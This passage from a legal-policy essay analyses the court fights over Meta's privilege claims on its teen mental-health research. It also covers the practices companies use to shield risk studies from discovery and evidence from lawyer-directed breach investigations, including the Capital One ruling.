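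The crime-fraud argument succeeded largely because of timing. In October 2022, federal lawsuits over social media and teenagers' mental health were combined into one multidistrict litigation, in which a single judge manages similar cases before trial. The earliest of the four documents dates from about five weeks later. Pending litigation normally helps a company claim work-product protection, but here it counted against Meta because Williams found probable cause to believe that the company had "sought and heeded" advice to "obfuscate its potential liability" in those cases.

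Williams relied on the broad D.C. version of the exception and did not specify whether she meant a crime, a fraud or other misconduct. She also did not compare drafts to see whether anyone had removed anything. She limited the ruling further in a footnote, writing that she had found only probable cause and that whether Meta had in fact acted on its lawyers' advice to commit a crime, fraud or misconduct was not before her.

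The next day, a Law360 case list reported that plaintiffs in the federal litigation wanted sanctions because a D.C. court had found that Meta "likely engaged" in crime, fraud or misconduct. That wording overstates the ruling, because probable cause is a lower bar than "likely". Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) quotes Meta's reply that these were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings.

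Meta asked Williams to reconsider. She refused, and Curley (2026) reports in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* that she said the company could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages. As a second reason for her ruling, she wrote that the messages, taken as true, were "direct evidence that Meta engaged in a consumer fraud", according to the *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the Chamber and NetChoice, another business group, filed in support of Meta. She also refused to allow an immediate appeal and gave Meta until 12 January to produce the documents, according to *Judge Blocks Meta's Bid to Hide Key Documents*, an article by Beasley Allen, a law firm that represents plaintiffs.

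### The federal ruling of January 2026

Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, who oversees discovery in the federal litigation, issued his ruling on the day of that deadline. Yuan's *Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case* (2026) reported it on 13 January, and Field's *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (2026) followed a day later. The fullest public account, Berman's *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, dates the decision 5 June 2026, but it is almost certainly the same ruling. The business groups' January brief quotes one of the same passages word for word, and Kang wrote that Meta might "imminently" produce the documents in Washington. The June date is probably when a public version appeared.

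The plaintiffs before Kang made a narrower argument than the one Williams accepted. They said Meta's lawyers had advised spoliation. California's ethics rules forbid lawyers to advise clients to destroy evidence or unlawfully alter it, and falsifying evidence is a crime. Kang agreed that such advice could lose its privilege, whether the client deletes a file or overwrites it so the original can't be recovered. All four documents were written after the litigation began, when Meta already had a duty to preserve evidence, so the question was whether the earlier text still existed.

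The first two documents concerned the proposal for an internal study called MYST. The researchers had discussed changing the proposal's wording, but one of them wrote that "ultimately" nobody did. Meta had already produced seven versions of the study, and it confirmed to Kang that it had kept versions of the proposal from before the lawyers' advice.

Kang found nothing about altering or destroying evidence in the third document's two redacted messages. At most, the record showed a discussion with lawyers about redesigning MYST. Earlier versions of the study's working documents survived in Google Vault, an archive for company files.

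The fourth document was different because the edits were made. After its lawyers suggested several changes to the text of a slide deck, Meta changed the deck but also kept the slides from before the advice.

Plaintiffs could therefore compare the old and new text of each document to see what had changed. Kang concluded that nothing had been destroyed or irreversibly altered. Berman, a practising lawyer, adds that the federal rule on lost electronic records would not have allowed sanctions here either.

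Meta had not given the plaintiffs these earlier versions before the dispute. Kang ordered it to produce them and made his ruling conditional on its doing so. If Meta failed to produce them, or if they did not exist, he wrote, "a fundamental premise of the Court's rulings would be lacking". The condition made sense because he was relying on Meta's own account of what its archives held. He denied the plaintiffs' request without prejudice, so they could bring it again.

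Kang issued a separate order on 18 May, which the court unsealed in early June. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that in-house lawyers had urged Meta to alter a slide deck. It also reports that a group of state attorneys general had repeatedly tried to obtain the lawyers' messages with an employee under the crime-fraud exception. Kang again ordered Meta to produce the original deck and let it withhold the messages. This may be the deck from the fourth document, since he had left the plaintiffs free to try again, or it may be a different one.

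### The Los Angeles ruling

Judge Carolyn Kuhl oversees similar lawsuits in California's state courts. In her 15 January ruling, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice quote it, she held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice about the direction of future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it, as long as evidence about the research "is not destroyed and is not concealed in litigation". She found no sign of destruction or concealment in the additional evidence the parties had given her.

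Plaintiffs in Kuhl's court can still tell a jury what Meta studied, how it described the results and that it did not publish them, but they cannot reveal the legal advice that may have led to those decisions. Her rule is broader than Kang's. He decided only what follows when someone edits a document and the old version survives, while her rule also seems to cover advice not to ask a question at all.

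### Where the judges parted

Kang acknowledged that he and Williams had reached different conclusions, and gave the governing law as one reason. The Ninth Circuit requires stronger proof than the probable cause Williams had to find. That difference probably mattered little, because a plaintiff would struggle to prove destruction under either standard if every draft survives and Meta hands them all over.

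How broadly the courts defined misconduct mattered more. Williams did not require evidence to have been destroyed, because she treated the attempt to obscure liability as misconduct in itself. Under a 2003 D.C. precedent, *In re Public Defender Service*, a client can lose the privilege even if the planned wrong fails. If Meta had sought the advice to hide evidence, the survival of the drafts would not necessarily have preserved its privilege claim in Washington.

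The two judges also had different evidence. Williams ruled on the four documents and the written arguments. Kang had sworn statements from the employees involved, and he questioned both sides. According to the business groups' brief, which draws on Meta's petition, this evidence included a statement that counsel never advised the researchers to "delete, conceal, alter, or amend research data, results, or conclusions". A lawyer could have reworded a slide without contradicting that statement, but only if the new wording did not change the results.

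Williams refused to consider such declarations when Meta asked her to reconsider. Meta had had earlier chances to submit them. She told the parties on 3 September 2025 that she would read the documents, and Meta filed a further brief two weeks later without challenging the accuracy of the messages. In any case, proof that the drafts survived would have rebutted a charge of spoliation (destroying evidence), but her October ruling did not depend on such a charge.

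The remaining disagreement is about whether lawyers may steer research when nobody destroys anything. The California result seems right for the first two documents, because the language stayed in the proposal and the plaintiffs can read it. The third is harder. If lawyers have a study redesigned to omit a question about a particular harm, the old plan will show which question was removed, but nobody will have collected teenagers' answers to it.

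Under Kuhl's rule, this advice is ordinary legal advice, consistent with a duty to preserve evidence but not to create it. Under Williams's reasoning, the same advice could be an attempt to obstruct the pending lawsuits. Williams's ruling identifies what is troubling about the messages but gives no way to distinguish this kind of advice from a lawyer's everyday warnings about risky documents. The California rulings are easier for companies and judges to apply, but they keep more of the lawyers' steering hidden.

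### The Chamber of Commerce's objections

In January 2026 Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an order from a higher court telling a trial judge to correct a ruling before the case ends. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation, and NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, filed a joint brief on 26 January. They took no position on whether Meta had broken the consumer-protection law.

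The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice objected above all to the word "obfuscate", which could describe almost any advice that lowers a client's legal risk. Company lawyers routinely warn employees that an opponent may read what they write, and review drafts for sentences that present one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion. Their brief cites a guide for in-house lawyers, *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, which warns that the words "this is negligence", even in someone's notes, can become damning evidence. Such advice makes an opponent's case harder to prove, but it isn't generally considered misconduct. The two groups argue that the client must have sought the advice intending to further a wrong, and that Williams made no such finding.

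The objection is stronger against her general wording than against the messages as she described them. Deleting "this is negligence" removes only a legal opinion, but a researcher who deletes a passage on teenagers' vulnerability because investigators might use it removes evidence of what the company knew. According to Kang, though, the disputed language in the first two documents was in a study proposal and stayed there.

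The groups also attacked her second reason, that the messages were evidence of consumer fraud. If that were enough, anyone who accused a company of fraud could read its lawyers' advice on the subject. They said Williams had not connected the internal messages with any false statement to the public. They also pointed out that in *Public Defender Service* the D.C. Court of Appeals had reversed a crime-fraud finding because the government had not shown that the communications furthered a wrong. This is their best argument, because a message can be strong evidence of a fraud without having helped anyone commit it. The District could reply that trimming internal research helps a company keep reassuring the public, but a court would still have to find that this happened.

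The groups said Williams should have held an evidentiary hearing or at least read the declarations. Otherwise, they warned, a company would have to reveal more of its confidential advice before a judge had decided whether to read the disputed documents. They also predicted that plaintiffs would threaten crime-fraud motions to force settlements and that employees would avoid asking lawyers for advice. One ruling on four documents isn't enough to test these predictions.

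### The appeals court declines to intervene

The Court of Appeals refused Meta's petition in July 2026. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) reports that the court said it would step in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to further a fraud. The court saw no "adequate basis for mandamus relief", according to Mealey's *D.C. Panel Denies Mandamus Petition Concerning Crime-Fraud Exception* (2026).

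The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) summarises the decision as holding that the trial court's "expansion" of the exception was not a clear and indisputable error. "Expansion" is the Chamber's own description. By this account, the court did not have to decide whether the trial judge was right, only whether the judge had made a clear and indisputable error.

Williams's orders therefore stand, but the appeals court did not endorse her reasoning or find that Meta had committed fraud. It also left open whether a company commits misconduct under D.C. law if it obscures its liability without destroying anything. Meta can presumably raise that question again if it appeals a final judgment.

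The refusal does not bind the California courts, although it may influence them. Kang had foreseen that the privilege dispute might become moot, and he allowed the plaintiffs to return if, for example, the four documents became public in another court. Giving the documents to the District's lawyers does not make them public, so Meta could still try to keep them sealed.

### Legal advice or business advice?

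Williams had assumed that the four documents were privileged, and the California rulings also depended on whether an exception applied. In August 2026 Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over a trial of four states' claims against Meta in Oakland, considered whether a lawyer's comments on research are legal advice. The states wanted Jason Sattizahn, the former virtual-reality researcher, to testify that in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Meta asked the judge to exclude his account of those conversations as privileged.

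She refused to issue a blanket ban, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). In her view, a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice, which is not protected "even when it involves risk". She said she would rule on each communication separately, and upheld Meta's privilege claim over one exhibit that consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion. She also doubted whether Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook.

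Meta pointed out that Kuhl had restricted Sattizahn's testimony in Los Angeles. Gonzalez Rogers replied that California's courts apply a different standard from federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, which look at the primary purpose of a communication. She gave the example of a lawyer who tells a researcher in a privileged message to change report "A", which the company then publishes as "A1". The message may stay secret, but the researcher can still testify about what was in A, as long as it doesn't concern something legal.

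Kang's order about the drafts has much the same effect, because the plaintiffs learn what changed but not what the lawyer said. Her view of ongoing research goes further. If it were applied to the four documents, they might not have been privileged at all, and the crime-fraud exception would have been unnecessary. But she was ruling on Sattizahn's testimony, and a lawyer worried about a pending lawsuit has a better claim to be giving legal advice than one reviewing routine product research.

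By then Meta's privilege claims were being challenged more broadly. *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March the plaintiffs announced they would seek sanctions over more than 73,841 documents that Meta had taken off its privilege logs and produced months after the deadline for gathering evidence. During the August trial, the states asked Gonzalez Rogers to make Meta re-review all of its privilege claims. Law360's *AGs Want Meta's Privilege Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial* quotes their lawyer as saying it seemed "logically impossible" that Meta had described the wrong legal standard in only one document. Late that month, at the hearing where she approved a $17.1 billion deal between Meta and 29 states, she raised concerns about how the company was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social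 Media Harms*.

In September a federal judge in California ordered Meta to re-review its privilege claims over 300 documents, though the order was not a finding that any of the claims was improper. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that the plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the shorthand for withheld documents in the logs. The hats prove very little, but the tens of thousands of claims Meta abandoned are much better evidence that it had withheld too much, even if it corrected some of the excess itself.

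## How does shielding defeat later discovery, and what still gets through?

The judges who disagreed about Meta's four documents were deciding who could read its lawyers' advice. Even in California, where Meta kept that advice secret, the plaintiffs got the earlier drafts of the research. A privilege claim slows an opponent down and hides the lawyers' reasoning, but the study usually still exists and can be found. Some other kinds of shielding are more effective because they start before anyone has recorded a finding or even looked for one.

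The table compares five practices from the position of an opponent who already has a lawsuit and the money to pursue it.

| Practice | What the opponent can still get | By what means | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege labels | Data, reports and most drafts, but seldom the lawyers' advice | Challenges to the privilege log; a judge's private review | Over three years for the four Meta documents; 12 to 43 years for tobacco papers |
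| Control of wording | Data, any earlier draft, the researcher's testimony | Ordinary requests; questions under oath | As long as the lawsuit takes |
| Restricted access | Nearly everything | Ordinary requests | As long as the lawsuit takes, compared with months for a leak |
| Deletion | Stray copies and people's memories; sometimes a penalty against the company | Searches of archives and of other people's files | As long as the lawsuit takes, or never |
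| Not running the study | Rejected proposals and remarks about them, but no result | Questions under oath; outside research | Often never |

### Privilege labels

David Levine, a law professor in San Francisco, told the Daily Journal that some in-house lawyers open meetings by telling employees that the conversation is privileged. He said such a label can cover too much and does not decide whether the privilege applies. If a judge rejects a company's claim of privilege over a document, the opponent gets the whole document. If the judge upholds the claim, the opponent can still ask for the data and question the researcher about what she found.

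Privilege labels work mainly by using up the opponent's time. The D.C. Court of Appeals refused to intervene over the four documents more than three and a half years after a researcher wrote the first of them. An opponent can't fight that hard over tens of thousands of documents. By the time Meta dropped its privilege claims over that many, the plaintiffs had lost the ordinary opportunity to question witnesses about them.

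The part that stays secret permanently is usually the lawyer's reasoning. A plaintiff may need it to prove that Meta changed a report for a bad motive, but parents who want to know whether the product is dangerous need the report itself.

### Control of wording

Comparing drafts doesn't help an opponent if the researcher learned which words to avoid before she started writing, as Meta's guidance encouraged, because her early drafts will be no franker than the final one.

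Vague wording does little to hide numerical findings. At the trial of four states' claims in Oakland in August 2026, the states used a 2021 survey that had asked Instagram users aged 13 to 15 about their experiences in a single week. According to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*, 27 per cent had witnessed bullying, 13 per cent had received unwanted sexual advances and 8.4 per cent had seen content about self-harm. The states also cited another survey's finding that one in five teenagers felt worse after using Meta's apps, while Meta cited the 41 per cent in the same survey who felt positive. A summary that gave only Meta's figure would have been accurate but misleading, and anyone with the full results could have corrected it.

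Rules about wording are better at preventing candid remarks. *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech’s “Top Priority”* (2026), a list of court exhibits from the advocacy group The Tech Oversight Project, quotes a September 2020 chat in which one Meta employee wrote that Instagram "is a drug". The chat later included the line "We're basically pushers". Plaintiffs value such lines because jurors remember them, but the employees were half joking and had measured nothing. If Meta trained its staff never to write like that, the public would lose little information about the danger.

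Vague wording does more harm when it hides a serious result from the people looking for it. Lawyers who receive millions of pages have to search them by keyword, and a search for "self-harm" will miss a slide that mentions only "negative experiences". An executive who reads the slide may also not realize how serious the result is.

### Restricted access

The State of Tennessee alleges in its complaint against Meta that the company limited internal access to alarming results rather than making them public. The Mississippi Attorney General (2024) devoted a section of that state's complaint to the same charge.

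Restricting access to research does little to keep it from an opponent in court. A discovery request goes to the company, which must search its files however many employees can open them. Access records may even help the plaintiff, because they can show which executives opened a report and when.

Leaks, unlike discovery, depend on what one person can read. Frances Haugen worked on political misinformation, yet her disclosures included 19 internal studies of teenagers' mental and physical health, according to Harvard's Shorenstein Center. Journalists published the findings within months. By contrast, the lawsuits over social media were more than three years old when Bloomberg Law's *‘Massive Legal Siege’ Against Social Media Companies Looms* (2025) reported that millions of pages of internal documents were about to reach courtrooms.

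Restricted access can still limit discovery indirectly, by preventing leaks. In American courts, a plaintiff generally has to file a complaint with plausible factual allegations before getting access to the defendant's files, and a leak can supply those facts. Without one, some cases may never reach discovery. It is unclear how many of the lawsuits against Meta depended on Haugen, but the first wave that the federal courts combined came about a year after her disclosures.

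Restricted access does not stop the people who did the research from disclosing it. The six researchers who went to Congress in 2025 had worked on the products they described. Sattizahn, for example, told senators that Meta's own data showed people in virtual reality overwhelmingly did not use its parental supervision tools. Restricted access mainly shuts out employees in Haugen's position, who doubt the company but did not work on the research.

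### Deletion

A deleted report may survive in an archive, in a colleague's inbox or with the contractor who collected the data. The California ruling on the four documents depended on earlier drafts that had survived in Meta's archive. If no copy survives, the opposing side has to rely on what people remember, as may be the case with the interview in Germany.

Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence but cannot recover it. The penalty over American Tobacco's missing research helped the Minnesota plaintiffs, but no smoker learned what the research had found. A company that deletes raw data on a routine schedule, before it has reason to expect a lawsuit, usually faces no penalty.

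People who accuse a company can also lose evidence. In the Oakland case, Meta tried to bar testimony from Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later advised Instagram on well-being, because he had deleted messages on Signal, a private messaging app. Judge Gonzalez Rogers called the motion a "Hail Mary" and denied it.

Deletion carries the most direct legal risk of the five practices because losing evidence can itself lead to a penalty. A cautious company therefore has a reason not to create the evidence.

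### Why a missing study is the hardest loss to repair

An opponent can sometimes prove that a company chose not to look. In a YouTube slide deck from September 2021, a commenter asks how the company was measuring users' well-being and answers, "we're not?" According to an undated YouTube draft on teenage viewers, staff did not know whether reminders to take a break or go to bed worked, and had not "looked too deeply". These remarks, also on The Tech Oversight Project's list, are useful evidence about YouTube's conduct, but they do not show how the reminders affected teenagers' sleep.

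A judge can order a company to hand over a survey only if the company ran one. A survey run years later is not a substitute, because someone who was 14 in 2022 can't reliably recall in 2026 what a particular week was like, and the app has changed since then. Outsiders often can't fill the gap because, although they can survey teenagers, they can't switch off a feature for a random half of Instagram's users and compare the two groups.

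The law puts some pressure on companies that avoid studying the risks of their products. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta liable to a young woman known in court as K.G.M. According to the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), the jurors agreed that Meta knew *or should reasonably have known* that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors, and they did not have to decide which. A company can therefore lose such a case without having studied the danger, if other evidence shows that it should have known. But a plaintiff will find that harder to prove without internal research, and a verdict for one user does not show how many others the product harmed.

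### The halted deactivation study

A study's findings can survive in internal documents even if the company stops the research. In 2020, Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, which tested the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The school districts suing Meta say the company then called off further work and decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about it had tainted the results.

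The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of lying to senators who asked in 2020 whether it could tell if heavier use by teenage girls was correlated with more signs of depression or anxiety. The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025) quotes an employee who asked whether, if the results were bad and leaked after Meta chose not to publish them, the company would look like the tobacco companies that kept their own findings to themselves.

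Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the study had found only that "people who believed using Facebook was bad for them felt better" after stopping. Fast Company reports that he also said published deactivation studies show the same effect, and that this effect does not show anything about how using the platform affects people.

Stone's objection is serious because participants know they have given up Facebook, so their expectations can influence how they say they feel. But that is a reason to run a better study. Researchers could ask people beforehand what they expect and check whether those who like Facebook also improve, or measure sleep as well as mood. Meta was well placed to do this and already had a first result to explain.

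He also points out that similar research is public, which reduces the harm from stopping. A university can pay volunteers to stay off an app for a week, and several research teams have done so. *Mountains of Evidence*, published in the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's newsletter After Babel, cites experiments on reducing social media use as part of the evidence that doing so improves mental health. Haidt is one of Meta's main critics, but even Stone accepts that other studies show the improvement. If Meta had instead dropped a test of its recommendation system, outsiders could not have replaced it in this way.

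The 2020 result became public in November 2025. Plaintiffs could get it because Meta had run the first stage and written down the outcome. There were no results from the follow-up work for them to get.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how these losses combine when a product has a serious problem. At an open firm, the chance that someone studies the problem is 0.9, the chance that they then record it plainly is 0.8, and the chance that the record then reaches outsiders is 0.5. The chance that all three happen is 0.36. At a shielding firm, the corresponding chances are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.35, and the chance that all three happen is 0.07.

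If each firm had 100 such problems, they would end up as follows:

| What happens to the problem | Open firm | Shielding firm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies it | 10 | 50 |
| Someone studies it but does not record it plainly | 18 | 30 |
| Someone records it plainly but outsiders never see it | 36 | 13 |
| Outsiders learn of it | 36 | 7 |

A lawsuit comes too late to change the first two rows. If a court forced the shielding firm to hand over every plain record, outsiders would learn of 20 problems instead of 7, which is still fewer than the 36 they learn of from the open firm without a court order.

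Shielding also makes the absence of bad news less reassuring. Suppose outsiders start by putting the chance that a product has a serious problem at 50 per cent, and suppose false alarms never occur. If *D* is the chance that a real problem comes to light, then after hearing of no problem they should put the chance of one at (1 − *D*) / (2 − *D*). For the open firm this is 0.64 / 1.64, or about 39 per cent. For the shielding firm it is 0.93 / 1.93, or about 48 per cent, which is barely below the initial 50 per cent.

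A firm that shields its research benefits if people mistake it for an open one, because they will then estimate the risk at 39 per cent when their estimate should still be 48 per cent.

The example leaves out a good deal. Doctors, parents and academics find some problems without the company's help, which makes silence more informative than it is here. But a company may shield its worst problems most carefully, which would make silence even less informative. A leaked slide may also be a false alarm.

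### What came out of the Meta cases

By these numbers, outsiders would learn very little from a shielding firm, but they have learned a lot from Meta. After Babel describes a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies made public through whistleblowers or lawsuits. If it counts studies the same way as the Shorenstein Center, Haugen's 19 are more than half of the total. Lawsuits would then account for at most 12 studies, though they also made public many emails, chats and strategy papers.

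The material helped produce very large payments. A New Mexico case ended in August 2026 with $942 million in damages against Meta. In March, the Los Angeles jury had found that Meta negligently designed or operated Instagram and failed to warn of the danger, and that both failures were substantial factors in harming K.G.M. Meta has appealed, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

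The Oakland trial ended without a verdict. It opened on 18 August, and eight days later the two sides announced a settlement worth up to $17.1 billion over ten years. *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) puts the guaranteed part at $12.1 billion or more. The other $5 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching restrictions and making their own payments, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). The $18 billion in that title is close to the total that the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) reaches by adding a separate agreement with Texas.

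Meta had denied the states' claims in court, and the settlement does not establish that they were true. The settlement also cut short the presentation of evidence in a trial that both sides expected to last about six weeks. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), an independent auditor will check Meta's compliance but will have access only to nonprivileged material.

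EPIC, a privacy group, says the states relied heavily on internal research and communications they obtained through discovery. Insiders also mattered, and *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes Béjar's testimony that young users encountered harm far more often than Meta publicly acknowledged. Meta's privilege claims did not keep enough evidence out of court to protect it from large payments.

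The public usually saw the documents later than the plaintiffs did. Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* reports that in October 2025, lawyers for the social media companies repeatedly objected when Judge Kuhl let a plaintiff's lawyer show documents before she had ruled on whether to keep them sealed. The docket of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists more partly unsealed Meta exhibits on 27 March 2026, two days after the Los Angeles verdict.

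### Most of the exhibits are older than the new rules

Meta changed its rules for sensitive research in late 2021. Earlier documents can show what it used to write down, but not whether the new rules worked.

The Tech Oversight Project's January 2026 list includes 17 dated internal Meta documents. Sixteen are from 2015 to 2020, and the other is a heavily redacted 2023 slide deck, "Controlling the Narrative", about using school networks to attract users. That deck is a marketing plan, so the list includes no dated harm research from after the change.

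Press accounts of the trials are consistent with this. International Business Times UK's *Meta Trial*, on the Los Angeles case, cites internal documents from 2018 and 2020. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Zuckerberg, Mosseri & Top Tech Execs Testify in Social Media Addiction Trials* adds one from 2015. In Oakland, the states showed a 2016 email about "teen time spent" and the 2021 survey. The survey dates from the year of the change, so it is at best a weak test of the new rules. Jurors in Los Angeles also saw figures for average daily use up to 2026, according to Particle's *Court Docs Show Instagram Tracked Rising Use, Prioritized Teens*, but those figures measure time spent on Instagram, not its effects on users.

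The new rules may not be the reason. Plaintiffs in failure-to-warn cases want to show that the company knew early, so they choose old documents. The list also covers exhibits from a few court filings, many of them about schools, and the advocacy group chose what to describe. As a rough comparison, three of the 15 dated internal documents it lists from Google, Snap and TikTok come from after 2021, compared with one of Meta's 17. Meta's rules would produce such a difference if they had worked, but with so few documents it could easily be chance.

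The new rules did not stop all research on harm, and some of it still reached plaintiffs. Their brief of November 2025 cites a 2022 audit that allegedly found Instagram had recommended 1.4 million potentially inappropriate adults to teenage users in a single day. The audit took about three years to come out, less time than the deactivation study. The plaintiffs also have several versions of the MYST study, which researchers were still discussing with lawyers in late 2022.

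These examples show that some useful research survived after 2021, but not what share of the later research has come out, because nobody outside Meta knows how much there is. The lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue and may bring out more of it. But if Meta's researchers were no longer allowed to ask teenagers about dieting and body image, as the whistleblowers say, the lawsuits will not recover answers from those years.

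## Does legal protection make companies study risks more, or less?

Defenders of legal protection argue that without it, much internal risk research would never be done, because no company wants to pay for evidence against itself. Critics answer that protection puts lawyers in charge of the research and makes it worse. Both claims are hard to test on tobacco companies or Meta, because outsiders have seen only part of their files. Computer break-ins and environmental audits offer better tests. In both fields, most companies seem to look for problems with or without protection, but when they investigate break-ins, trying to secure protection can strongly affect what they write down.

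### The argument for protection

In *Upjohn*, the Supreme Court argued that employees speak frankly to a lawyer only if the conversation stays private, and that a lawyer who doesn't know the facts cannot tell the company how to obey the law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice relied on this argument when they objected to the D.C. ruling on Meta's documents, quoting the Court's warning that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all". Uncertainty matters because employees have to decide whether to speak long before a judge decides whether privilege applies.

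Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, describe a common worry that firms check themselves too rarely because they fear others will use the findings against them. Suppose a study costs $1 million and would lead to improvements worth $6 million to the company. If there is a one-in-five chance that the findings will add $40 million to a court award, the expected legal cost is $8 million, and the company is better off not running the study. With full legal protection, it would gain $5 million from the study, and its customers would get a safer product.

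This second argument is the stronger one for risk research. Attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, which can waive it without asking the employee, so it does little to reassure a researcher who is afraid of losing her job. It also doesn't protect the underlying facts from discovery, so a company that fears the result of a study, rather than a conversation about it, needs some other protection. It needs less of that protection if a court would make it pay even without the study, because it *should* have known of the danger. In that case, ignorance saves it much less than $40 million.

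### The argument against it

American companies mostly get this protection by involving lawyers. A lawyer preparing for a lawsuit has good reason to narrow the questions, soften the wording and limit the number of readers, as lawyers for Brown & Williamson did. In the example above, the $6 million depends on engineers reading the results and changing the product, so even a well-protected study is not worth paying for if the lawyers keep the results from them.

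### Break-in investigations run by lawyers

A company that suspects a break-in often calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer then hires and directs the technical investigators. Outside lawyers directed 49 per cent of the security firm CrowdStrike's investigations in 2020, according to a report by the firm cited in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023).

To find out how this arrangement affects the work, they held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes. They spoke to 23 lawyers and to forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. The sample included lawyers from 70 per cent of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers, but no in-house lawyers. They took notes instead of recording, because recording made people uncomfortable, and later sent participants a summary of the findings to check.

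None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. Several lawyers said they were especially unlikely to want one if the company's security had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely. The reports that do get written therefore probably make corporate security look better than it is.

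When lawyers did allow a report, they helped to write it. One lawyer told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled two or three days of argument with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable.

Several lawyers particularly wanted to avoid written recommendations. One said that if investigators list nine improvements and the client makes only three, the list could become evidence after the next break-in. Investigators said spoken advice was a poor substitute, because the employee who hears it may leave and the technical staff have nothing to show managers when they ask for money. One investigator said it was also impractical for long lists, such as 7,000 network addresses that a client needs to block.

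Many of the lawyers thought spoken advice was enough, and they had some good reasons for caution about early drafts. In one case a chief executive immediately decided that hackers had got in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps showed the attack had begun earlier. Some lists of recommendations were little more than advertisements for the investigators' other services. These problems are reasons to edit a report carefully, but they do not explain why a lawyer would want no report at all once investigators have established what happened.

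The lawyers' statements are the strongest part of this evidence because they describe practices that reflect badly on the legal profession. But Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common a practice is or prove what causes it.

### The Capital One ruling

Many of the lawyers said they were reluctant to ask for reports because of recent court decisions, especially one against the American bank Capital One. In 2019 a hacker stole the personal data of about 100 million of the bank's customers. The day after discovering the theft, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. The two then hired Mandiant, a security company, to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers first.

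Customers sued Capital One and asked for Mandiant's report. A magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, and District Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the order on 25 June 2020. He had to decide only whether the report was work product, according to National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute* (2020). Capital One failed to show that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without the prospect of a lawsuit.

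Two facts counted heavily against the bank. It had first retained Mandiant in November 2015, and after the theft it requested the same analysis as in the old contract (Hutnik, 2020, *District Court Affirms Need to Turn Over Data Breach Report*). It had also shared the report widely, including with its board, four regulators and its accountants, according to Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel*. The magistrate judge took this sharing as evidence that the bank had wanted the report mainly for business and regulatory reasons, but did not treat it as a waiver.

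The decision was a fairly ordinary use of the work-product rule, and other courts had already ordered companies to hand over similar reports. Even so, lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that it changed their practice. One said that about 75 per cent of cases had a written report before the ruling, and that fewer than 25 per cent now did. Another had received no reports since, "because I tell them not to".

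Lawyers also let even fewer people read the findings and hired investigators who had never worked for the client. One lawyer said the law firm now sometimes hired the investigators on its own, and recommended paying them from the client's legal budget. Few lawyers ran separate legal and technical investigations. Hiring investigators new to the client may help a privilege claim, but they have to learn how the client's network is built while trying to find out how far the attack has spread.

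Defenders of protection can fairly point out that lawyers allowed less to be put in writing when protection became less certain, which is broadly consistent with the candour argument. But companies kept investigating, and under the tests that courts apply, a company can strengthen its claim in ways that make the investigation less useful, such as keeping the report from its technical staff and leaving out advice on how to prevent the next attack.

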